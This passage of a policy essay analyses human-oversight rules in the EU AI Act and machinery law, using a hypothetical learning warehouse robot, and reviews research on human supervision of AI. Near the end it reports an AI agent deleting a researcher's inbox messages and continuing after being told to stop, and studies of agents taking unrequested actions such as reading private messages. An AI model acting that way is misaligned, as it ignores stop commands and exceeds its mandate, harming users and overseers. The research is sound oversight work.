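Campaigners and some researchers wanted explicit rules for wider reasons. Access Now's *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions*, written when the expert group published its recommendations in June 2019, said the recommendations fell short of what was needed to enforce human rights standards. The digital-rights organisation's policy manager, Fanny Hidvegi, sat on the group. SHERPA's *Regulatory Framework*, from an EU-funded project on the ethics of AI, called for mandatory rules that authorities could enforce before and after a system reaches its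 users. It wanted them to be detailed enough for developers and users to understand their obligations and for authorities to monitor compliance.

Detailed rules have advantages in the case of the warehouse robot. An inspector can establish in a minute whether the robot has a working stop button, whereas a dispute about whether its learned behaviour is "safe" could last for months. Detailed rules also benefit the workers, because they did not choose to delegate anything to the robot and have no access to its risk assessment. But such rules help only if they specify the right details, and a working stop button does not show that anyone will know when to press it.

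A stricter option is to bar safety functions from learning during use. The robot could still learn which aisles are quick, but the parts that detect people and apply the brakes would stay as they were when the manufacturer tested them. According to the Commission, this was already close to normal practice in healthcare in 2020. The manufacturer could still improve the safety functions through updates that it tests first. The drawback is that a robot that keeps failing to detect kneeling workers can't correct itself on the spot, though few people would want it to adjust its braking by trial and error.

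Such a ban would also have to cover every setting on which a safety function depends, including the maximum speed, because a scanner that has not changed can become inadequate if the machine learns to move faster. EU legislators did not adopt such a ban. They require a notified body to examine safety components with self-evolving behaviour, which would make little sense if those components were banned.

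In its impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission also considered whether to put new requirements into the laws for each type of product or into one law for all kinds of AI, and it chose a single law. Grozdanovski and De Cooman, in *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights*, studied the public consultations and concluded that the Commission had disregarded the evidence it gathered on this question. They also observe that the AI Act deals largely with threats to human rights, which are hard to quantify, rather than with measurable threats of physical harm. A robot that drives too fast is a measurable threat, so their criticism gives some support to those who wanted machinery law to deal with it. The July 2026 amendments have since moved most AI requirements for machines back toward the Machinery Regulation.

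### The demand in November 2026

Governments now express the demand for control more strongly. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems. According to the Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham wants countries to agree on four "guardrails" during Britain's presidency of the G20 next year, in what Burnham calls a Manchester Compact:

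- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham's main worry is AI that builds better AI with little or no human involvement, a very different case from a pallet robot. But much like the Commission in 2020, he argues from systems that change in ways nobody directed to a demand that people stay in charge. Getting everyone to agree would be hard. In September, President Trump told the United Nations that he would resist attempts to rein in what he called "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. By the time of the committee hearing, Burnham could borrow the word "guardrails"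 from Trump, according to the transcript published by the MP Liam Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

The guardrails are political aims with no legal force, and product law already contains parts of them. A manufacturer must tell the authorities immediately if its machine endangers people, and notified bodies are a kind of independent expert. The most useful addition for the warehouse robot would be a way to tell when it is going wrong, because EU product law has no routine check on what a robot has learned. A duty to make departures from the tested behaviour visible would help whether the response was a person pressing stop, an automatic limit or a recall.

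Independent checks would also change. A notified body typically examines a product before it goes on sale, whereas Burnham suggested that experts might work inside AI companies, where they could see problems in a model before a robot manufacturer built it into a product. Byrne, who was questioning Burnham, pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an outside evaluator published about its safety work. An expert inside a company is less useful to a robot manufacturer if the company can decide what the manufacturer can read.

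The demand that AI should do what people want goes further than product safety law, which requires only that a product be safe. It may also be impossible to guarantee that AI will do so. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wrote to Burnham the day before the hearing. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the institute's leaders said there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. In a passage that Burnham read to the committee, they added that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control it, though they were highly uncertain about this.

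If they are right, no manufacturer could promise to comply with a law that required products to follow their designers' intentions. A manufacturer can still promise that its robot will not exceed 1.5 metres per second, provided that the part enforcing the limit does not learn.

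## The human oversight requirement and the products it reaches

EU legislators adopted an explicit human oversight requirement in 2024, as Article 14 of the AI Act. It covers every high-risk AI system, whether or not the system keeps learning after sale. Providers don't have to comply until December 2027 at the earliest, because the July 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties. Under the same amendments, Article 14 no longer applies directly to machinery, including the warehouse robot.

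### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the text as amended, has five paragraphs. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design and build high-risk systems, including their displays and controls, so that people can "effectively" oversee them for as long as they are in use. People oversee the system after the sale, but the provider must make that possible beforehand. If nobody could effectively supervise a warehouse robot, its manufacturer would be in breach on the day of sale, however attentive the staff were.

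Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights during intended use or reasonably foreseeable misuse. The paragraph singles out risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on risk management and data quality. Oversight therefore supplements those requirements, and a manufacturer can't skip testing and count on a supervisor to catch the mistakes.

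Paragraph 3 requires oversight to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. Where technically feasible, the provider can build measures into the product, such as an alarm that sounds when the robot exceeds a certain speed. It can also identify measures for the deployer, such as walking the aisles once an hour. Because it may use either kind or both, a provider could try to satisfy the article mostly through its instruction manual, as long as those measures match the risk. The provider chooses both kinds of measures before the sale, when nobody knows what a product that learns in use will learn.

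Paragraph 4 is the core of the article. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people assigned to oversee it can do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance";
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output, a tendency called automation bias;
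- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or something similar, so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

Stopping a robot is not enough to put it in a safe state, because it could stop with a pallet raised above someone's head. The designers have to work out in advance what the robot should do with its load and where it is allowed to stop.

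Paragraph 5 applies only to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This is the only case in which the article requires a person to approve each decision. For other high-risk systems, someone must be able to step in, an arrangement engineers call human-on-the-loop.

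### The people who do the overseeing

Article 14 applies to providers, so it does not by itself ensure that a warehouse that buys a supervisable robot will have anyone supervise it. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the matching duty for deployers, who must use a high-risk system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

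Authority may be the hardest of these to provide. A supervisor who has to phone a manager before halting the night's deliveries lacks real authority, even with a stop button within reach. Support presumably includes enough time to do the job, so a shift leader who also answers the phones and signs for parcels might not have enough support.

The two articles depend on each other, because a trained supervisor can't detect a change that the robot doesn't display, and the display only helps if someone qualified looks at it. Neither article gives a role to the people at the packing tables, who are closest to the robot and likely to notice odd behaviour first. The warehouse could assign one of them to oversight, or at least tell the packers whom to alert, but the Act doesn't specify this.

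Legislators loosened a related duty in July 2026. The original Act required all providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, they need only take measures to support the development of that literacy and don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Article 26 remains stricter, because a deployer breaches it by assigning an incompetent supervisor.

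### The warehouse robot under Article 14

If Article 14 applied directly to the warehouse robot, it would help most with the kneeling worker whom the camera software fails to detect. The manufacturer would have to explain the software's limitations. If the manual disclosed that the tests covered only people standing and walking, the supervisor could keep floor-level work out of the robot's aisles. If the manufacturer didn't know about the weakness, the supervisor could still stop the robot after a near miss and bar it from the packing area. Because the model is frozen, what the staff learned from that near miss would still apply later.

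The article helps much less with the shrinking gap. The gap falls below the tested minimum of 0.5 metres on trip 35, after three and a half hours. By the end of an eight-hour shift, after 80 trips, the robot would pass people at about 20 centimetres. A supervisor would probably notice that, but by then the robot would have spent more than half the shift at untested distances. A fleet of 35 robots sharing one setting would fall below the tested minimum in six minutes.

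A supervisor can recognise "unexpected performance" only by comparing it with what they expect, and people's expectations shift with what they see every day. Article 14 doesn't require the robot to display a baseline. On a strict reading, overseeing this robot "effectively" requires a screen that shows the current gap next to the tested minimum and warns the supervisor when the gap falls below it. A live camera picture, a stop button and a line in the manual about adaptive behaviour would be enough on a lenient reading.

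The demanding reading makes better sense of the text. Legislators specifically mentioned unexpected performance, and nobody can see a change of 1 or 2 centimetres on a camera picture. The warning would also be cheap to add. But the words "as appropriate and proportionate" let a manufacturer argue that the warning isn't required, and an inspector who finds a working stop button may not ask for more.

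Stopping the robot doesn't undo what it has learned. If the supervisor presses the button after trip 35 and restarts the robot ten minutes later, it will still keep only 0.49 metres away. None of the five abilities lets the supervisor switch off the learning or restore earlier settings. The closest is the power to "reverse the output", but the robot's output is most naturally read as a movement, and reversing a movement doesn't change the setting that produced it. The supervisor could refuse to use the robot at all, but that is a crude way to correct one distance setting. A reset would be more useful for a product that learns in use, but a manufacturer could comply with the letter of Article 14 without providing one.

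### Whether the article answers the 2020 question

For high-risk systems, Article 14 adds the explicit oversight requirement that the Commission found missing in 2020. The requirement applies from the design stage for as long as the system is in use. It also covers departures from the designers' intentions, at least in general terms, because it mentions unexpected performance. In the preamble to the 2026 amendments, the European Union's legislators listed "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the Act's high-risk requirements address.

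However, the system's risk class triggers the duty. This improves on the 2020 argument in one respect, because a rule covering only self-learning products might have missed the frozen model that fails to detect the kneeling worker.

Article 14 doesn't require human oversight of a product that learns in use unless the product is high-risk, however far it strays from its original behaviour. For high-risk products, the duty is the same whether or not they learn in use, although learning can quickly make the evidence from before sale out of date. The overseer must understand the system's capacities and limitations, but the article doesn't require the provider to refresh that understanding as the system changes. It therefore leaves open what the law should add to the oversight requirement for high-risk products that learn in use.

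The amended Act does mention learning in its list of codes that show which kinds of AI each notified body is competent to assess. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 added the list, and one code is for "AI systems that learn from their environment". Agentic AI falls under another code, for emerging technologies. These codes may lead to better-qualified assessors, but they don't require anything of the product. The list has no code for machinery, because the same amendments moved machinery elsewhere.

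South Korea made a similar choice. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires businesses that supply "high-impact" AI to arrange for people to manage and supervise it. Whether a system is high-impact depends largely on its field of use, such as healthcare or energy, and the definition does not consider whether the system continues to learn. The Act itself is much briefer than Article 14 about what supervisors must be able to do.

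### Dates and product groups

An AI system can become high-risk under the AI Act in two ways. It may have a use listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification. Or it may be a product covered by the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, if that product requires an outside conformity assessment. For products in Section A of Annex I, the AI Act applies alongside the product's own law. For products in Section B, most of the Act doesn't apply, and the sector's own law has to include equivalent requirements.

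| AI system | Oversight requirement | Date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk use listed in Annex III | Article 14 | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk system in a Section A product, such as a medical device | Article 14 | From 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk system in machinery, now in Section B | Equivalent rules in the Machinery Regulation, still to come | By 2 August 2028 |
| Any system that is not high-risk | None under Article 14 | None |

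Legislators first set 2 August 2026 as the general start date, with the last rules following a year later. They postponed the high-risk duties because the standards were late and many countries had not yet set up authorities to enforce the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, now gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. Even then, the duties won't immediately apply to every unit on sale, because a transition rule exempts designs that were already on the market and have not changed significantly.

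The Commission may reduce the duties for Section A products before they take effect. By 2 August 2027 it must identify cases where a product's own law already protects people as well as the AI Act does, and it may limit the Act's requirements in those cases, including Article 14. The oversight rules for a medical device could therefore come partly from medical device law.

### Which parts count as safety components

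The route through Annex I depends heavily on what counts as a safety component. The Act already covered any component that fulfils a safety function or whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property. The July amendments define a safety function as one whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property. Under the preamble, the provider determines that purpose.

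A new paragraph excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Another paragraph still includes any AI system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety, whatever its purpose.

The software that recognises people and triggers the robot's brakes is clearly a safety component. The software that chooses routes and speeds would endanger people as surely as a bad brake if it learned to drive too fast for the laser scanner to stop the robot in time. But the manufacturer would probably treat this software as excluded at first, because it looks like performance optimisation.

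Whether the exception applies to it depends on the words "failure or malfunctioning". The manufacturer could argue that nothing failed, since the software was built to save time and did so. An authority could reply that choosing a speed at which the robot can't stop is a failure, even if the program ran exactly as written. The authority's reading fits the purpose of the exception better. But the definition uses words that usually describe broken parts, and when learned behaviour causes problems, often nothing has broken.

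The distance the robot keeps from passers-by is even harder to classify. A manufacturer could describe it as a courtesy feature and leave collision protection to the scanner. Lawyers expect disputes over such features. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing about the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, single out the line between assistance functions and safety-critical control. They advise companies to decide early which side a function falls on, because market access and liability depend on it.

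The German machinery makers' association VDMA had asked for a narrower definition that excluded any component a product needs in order to function, to match the Machinery Regulation's definition. Under that wording, a manufacturer could have argued that a driverless robot's person-detection software was not a safety component, because the robot can't drive without software that detects what is ahead. Legislators did not adopt the proposal.

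Learning matters to the second condition, an outside conformity assessment, because self-evolving safety components are among the few categories for which machinery law requires one. Unless the pallet robot falls into another category that requires outside assessment, it will be high-risk only if its safety functions count as self-evolving. Whether any version of Article 14 applies to the robot could therefore depend on the undefined term "self-evolving", even though the article itself may not treat learning systems differently.

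If "self-evolving" means learning in use, a frozen person-detection model might not be high-risk, and the kneeling worker would lose human oversight. Oddly, the rule would then cover robots that keep learning, where oversight helps least, but not those with frozen models, where it helps most. If the term also includes models that learned only before sale, as Intertek argues, both robots would be covered.

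### How machinery is to get its own version

Only the Act's classification rule, an article on real-world testing and some closing provisions now apply to high-risk AI in machinery. Its rules on supervised test schemes will also apply once requirements equivalent to the Act's are in place for machinery. The Commission must add those requirements through delegated acts, which amend parts of a law under powers that legislators have given it. The requirements must reflect the Act's whole section on high-risk systems, including Article 14 on human oversight, and its articles on quality management, logs, post-market monitoring and incident reports.

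Parliament or the Council of member states can still block a delegated act. They have two months to object after the Commission notifies them, and either can extend this period by two months, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, which reproduces the amendments. The Commission would have to finish by early April 2028 to allow for the full objection period before the deadline of 2 August 2028. Manufacturers would want the text much earlier because they can't redesign a robot in four months.

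*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) reports that the Commission has begun work on the proposal. No draft appears to be public as of early December 2026. The most important question about the robot is whether the draft will copy Article 14 word for word, with its unclear baseline and missing reset, or specify what a machine that learns in use must show its supervisor. The Commission has to ensure protection consistent with the AI Act, but that requirement seems to leave room for more precise wording.

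Article 26 is not on the list of provisions that the delegated acts must reflect, which is understandable because the annex they will amend covers how manufacturers design and build machines. But even if the acts reflect every listed provision faithfully, they would require the manufacturer to build a robot that somebody can oversee without requiring the warehouse to assign anybody competent to do it. That second requirement would have to come from workplace safety law. The AI Act's literacy duty couldn't substitute for it, because on a literal reading that duty is also among the provisions that no longer apply to high-risk AI in machinery.

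### The dispute over the transfer

The case for moving machinery was that two laws regulated the same risks. Legislators wrote in their preamble that applying both to machines "might lead to overlaps" and that the sector needed simpler rules. DIGITALEUROPE's *Omnibus joint industry letter* (March 2026), signed by more than 50 European and national associations, warned that overlapping and possibly conflicting documentation and assessments could delay certification and the arrival of new products.

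After negotiators reached a deal in May, DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) announced that manufacturers would no longer face "double conformity assessment". It estimated that a typical small or medium-sized company would save up to €600,000 in the first year, based on a 2025 study from the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute. The figure comes from an organisation that had campaigned for the change.

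The amount of real duplication is open to doubt. The AI Act requires makers of Section A products to check the AI requirements as part of the assessment procedure in their own product law, so a manufacturer generally faced two sets of requirements within one procedure. A few paragraphs before justifying the move, legislators wrote that the Act complements product laws "without duplicating them", and they listed ways to combine the paperwork.

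Some duplication was still possible. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, describes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) one assessment of an AI safety component under the AI Act and another of the complete machine under machinery law. The move prevents this duplication in principle, but EUROGIP says the move's real effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

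VDMA wanted machinery moved to Section B, but while the compromise was being negotiated it complained that legislators were adding complicated new provisions to the plan. If they couldn't agree on a substantial simplification, it preferred to keep the original rules, because a halfway solution might cause more confusion than it removed. Machinery makers got the move they had asked for, but for up to two years they won't know exactly what will replace the old requirements.

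The unions object to the same uncertainty. The day after negotiators reached the deal, industriAll Europe, which represents workers in mining, manufacturing and energy, called it a dangerous turning point. It expects a regulatory gap, fragmented enforcement and weaker protection. It also sees the deal as part of a pattern, and says the number of machine categories subject to outside assessment fell from 25 to six during the negotiations on the Machinery Regulation in 2023.

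Ståhl and Romani, who write for the European Trade Union Confederation, describe a forklift whose AI is supposed to detect people and apply the emergency brake. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the AI doesn't recognise the person, and the driver brakes just in time. Afterwards, no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. They fear that the new rules will be weaker than the old ones, and that narrowing the definition of "safety component" further could exclude AI-supported braking.

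The present definition covers such a brake, since it is meant to prevent injuries. A faithful transfer would also address the missing record, because the Commission must carry over the Act's provisions on logs. The example is more troubling for the pallet robot, which has no driver on board to brake. If its person detection fails, the supervisor may be at a screen on the other side of the building.

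Their description of a two-year limbo is accurate, but the main cause is that legislators postponed the duties for all Annex I products, not the transfer. Makers of medical devices, for example, don't have to comply with Article 14 before August 2028 either. In the meantime, machinery will be subject to the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027 and has its own safety requirements for autonomous and self-evolving machines, although these don't match the AI Act's full list.

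The unions have a better argument about the risk of delay. Article 14 will start to apply to high-risk AI in Section A products on 2 August 2028 without any further decision. For machinery, the transfer has replaced that rule with an obligation on the Commission to write a new one. If the Commission misses its deadline, or if Parliament or the Council objects to the text, machinery manufacturers will have no equivalent of Article 14 to comply with.

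Parliament accepted that risk when it approved the amendments on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The vote was on the whole package, including the new dates and the ban on "nudification" apps, so it doesn't show how many members favoured the change for machinery.

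### The European standard on oversight

Much of what "effectively" means in practice will depend on a harmonised standard. Following the standard gives manufacturers a presumption of conformity only once the Commission has published a reference to it. The European standards bodies are preparing prEN 18229-3 to cover oversight. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a page from the German standards institute DIN, says the draft was published on 7 August 2026. Anyone could comment on it in Germany's public enquiry, which ended on 7 October.

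The draft is therefore well short of a finished standard with legal effect. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies responsible, decided to speed up their work on AI as an "exceptional and temporary measure" (CEN and CENELEC, 2025), but the oversight draft still took another ten months to reach the enquiry.

The draft provides terminology, requirements and guidance on human oversight, mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market. DIN describes it as not specific to any sector, so it is useful to makers of both medical devices and recruitment software. But a standard this general is unlikely to require a pallet robot to display its passing distance. Legislators have asked for more specific help, so the Commission must request standards that let companies meet the AI Act and the law on their own products together. Those standards could include this sort of detail.

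Machine makers may use the AI Act's standards until machinery law has its own. But a presumption of conformity is only as useful as the requirements behind it, and the Commission hasn't written most of those yet. Ståhl and Romani similarly argue that standards can't create a protection that the legislation doesn't guarantee. Manufacturers still have to assess their machines' risks. Taylor Wessing (2026) advises them to work from current technical standards, and to also consider the state of science and technology if they want to avoid liability. In the shrinking gap example, that could already mean an alarm at 0.5 metres, since the manufacturer knows that its tests stopped there.

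## Whether people can supervise such products

An alarm at 0.5 metres protects the packers only if somebody responds to it. Article 14 obliges providers to make effective supervision possible, but it can't ensure that people supervise well. To deal with the shrinking gap, a supervisor must notice that the robot is behaving differently, understand what the difference means, decide to intervene, and do so before anyone gets hurt. If a supervisor had a 90% chance of succeeding at each task, independently of the others, they would succeed at all four only about two-thirds of the time.

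Researchers have mostly tested people who receive advice from a computer, such as doctors and bank staff, or who check the work of a software agent. These experiments are better evidence about attention and judgement in general than about supervising moving machines that can injure someone.

### Noticing a departure

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour, with an operator behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. Its software detected the pedestrian, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before the impact, but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.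 Uber's engineers had designed the system not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent a crash, and relied on the operator to brake hard in that case.

The operator was looking down at a phone, which had been streaming a video for the whole trip. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. According to the investigators, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and react, so the task was probably within human ability. They also ruled out her experience and knowledge of the system as factors.

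But the car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was on its second lap of a fixed route. The operator had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds. The investigators call this automation complacency, in which people stop paying proper attention to a system that rarely fails. Research they reviewed from several industries suggests that the more reliable a system is, the worse its operators are at detecting its failures.

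Uber had made the operator's job harder. Five months earlier, it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. It had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference.

The operator broke a company ban on phones, which shows that training and a written rule are not enough to ensure attention, though a single crash can't show how often supervisors fail. The software's fault had little to do with learning in use: it did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk, much as the warehouse robot's camera software had never encountered a kneeling worker. Somebody watching 35 reliable robots on a screen would have a job as dull as the operator's, and less reason to worry about their own safety.

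A related problem is automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine's output. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, singles out an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of this bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

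Other medical studies report much lower figures. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent. In a randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), adopting wrong advice caused harm in 0.2 per cent of observations.

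These figures conflict less than they seem to, because the radiologists' figures cover only the cases where the advice was wrong, whereas the lower ones cover all cases. If an AI is wrong once in 500 cases and people always follow it, harm occurs in 0.2 per cent of cases even though nobody ever catches an error. The low figures are good news for patients, but they don't show that the doctors would make good overseers, because oversight matters only when the AI is wrong.

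The warehouse robot acts rather than giving advice, so these results apply to it only indirectly. They apply more closely to its status screen. A supervisor who sees a green light next to each robot is getting advice that everything is fine, and will probably be slow to doubt it.

### Understanding what has changed

Noticing something odd is of little use to supervisors unless they can tell whether it matters. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) examined how far people get in noticing problems and judging their importance. They gave 36 programmers short tasks to complete with an AI coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks did not catch. The researchers had told all the programmers that these checks covered only basic functions.

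One such fault was in a billing program that ignored refunds. Testing a charge together with an equal refund would reveal the fault, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example wouldn't.

The programmers worked on 71 tasks with a hidden fault:

| Stage reached | Tasks out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk relevant to the task | 40 |
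| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more by other routes, bringing the total to 28, or 39 per cent. Most of the failures came early, when people checked something but not the right thing. In five cases they had the evidence but didn't see what it meant. Confidence was a poor guide, since people rated theirs at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the fault in place. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the faults and beginners 17 per cent, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

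The tasks were short and had no real consequences, and one participant gave this as a reason for not trying harder. Even so, the pattern fits the warehouse. A supervisor who walks the aisles once an hour does some checking, but learns nothing about the gap unless they measure it and know that the manufacturer's tests stopped at 0.5 metres.

A better display might help people supervise these products. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a technology company used the agent's normal display, which lists each step it takes. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of the 12 finished attempts were wrong.

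The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Another 12 employees used both displays to judge finished results, half of which were wrong. They were right 77 per cent of the time with the new display and 73 per cent with the old one, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues do not regard as a meaningful improvement. When they rejected a wrong result, they took 230 seconds with the new display, compared with 271 with the old one. But when they accepted a wrong result, they were more confident with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

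With 12 participants, these numbers are rough. The reasons participants gave are at least as informative. Across the studies, people often accepted a wrong answer because the agent had approached the task reasonably. The robot's notes about quick trips without complaints could mislead a supervisor in the same way.

### Deciding to intervene

A supervisor has to overrule the machine when it is wrong and leave it alone when it is right. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, measured in standard deviations) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

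The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one experiment, an AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73 per cent accuracy and people with 55 per cent, and together they reached 69 per cent. In the same researchers' test with bird photographs, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 per cent and together they reached 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI.

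In a newer analysis of 420 papers on generative AI, the same team found much the same pattern (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers made small checks.

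Neither analysis tests safety supervision. In over 95 per cent of systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, whereas a robot acts unless somebody stops it. The experiments also mostly measured average performance. A supervisor who slows a robot all year but prevents one crushed foot might lower that average and still be worth having. The split is still a useful guide to where a person is likely to help. People recognise a kneeling colleague better than the robot's software does, though the software is better at tracking a gap to the centimetre.

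People also cannot detect some faults by looking at any single decision. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI that either discriminated or was designed to be fair. The professionals followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases, regardless of whether it was biased. In the centre's summary, the EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

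Discrimination differs from a collision because people may disagree about what is fair in a way they wouldn't about a crushed foot. But bias, like a trend in passing distances, shows up only across many cases. One rejected applicant or one pass at 0.49 metres reveals little, so a person who reviews cases one by one isn't well placed to see either problem.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a supervisor with a stop button. In it, 113 people who don't work in software supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. A third group set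 rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

People who decided on every action blocked 60 per cent of the unrequested ones. The second group blocked 54 per cent and the rule-setters only 40 per cent. The rule-setters had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decisions. When asked, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. All three groups felt highly in control.

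Some of these approvals were reasonable, since calling the airport to confirm a flight is helpful even if nobody asked for it. Participants also had nothing real at stake, and those in the first group spent about eight seconds on each decision. Yan recruited extra participants for the rule-setting group after the random assignment, so the comparison between groups is less reliable than the main finding that people let through a large share of the actions they could have stopped.

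Frequent approval requests probably make supervision worse. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar approval prompts and becoming less careful over time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports about AI agents and files. In 80 of them, the agent's actions had been approved automatically, sometimes because users had turned off the prompts rather than answer hundreds per session.

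In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview of the research, points out that people also sometimes rely too little on AI and introduce errors into correct results. Stopping a warehouse robot needlessly mostly wastes time, but a robot that halts in a busy aisle can create a hazard.

### Acting in time

For hazards that develop within seconds, automatic braking is a better safeguard than a supervisor, who may make the right decision too late. In Tempe, the car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, and an attentive driver would have had to brake fully within 1.9 seconds of that moment to stop in time. An alert person can do that, but with little time to spare. In tests the investigators describe, a standard Volvo of the same model with its emergency braking switched on either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or hit it at a much lower speed.

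Supervisors have more time to respond when a product changes slowly, but checking for a fault takes longer than braking. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. The single robot leaves its tested range slowly enough for a supervisor to investigate, but the fleet with one shared setting does so in six minutes. Programming and supervising robots are too different for an exact comparison, but a supervisor who has to work out what is wrong could easily need more than six minutes.

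The stop command also has to work. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an AI agent to ask for confirmation before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and continued when told to stop. An emergency stop that cuts a robot's power is more dependable because it doesn't rely on the learned software.

### Supervising a product that keeps changing

People learn when to trust a machine by using it. They build a picture of what it does well and where it fails, which psychologists call a mental model. If the machine changes, their mental model can become wrong without their knowing.

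Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, measured this with an online game. Players labelled objects as defective or not, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80 per cent of the time. Marvin's mistakes followed a pattern players could learn, such as always being wrong about blue squares. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents, and working out the answer without Marvin earned nothing.

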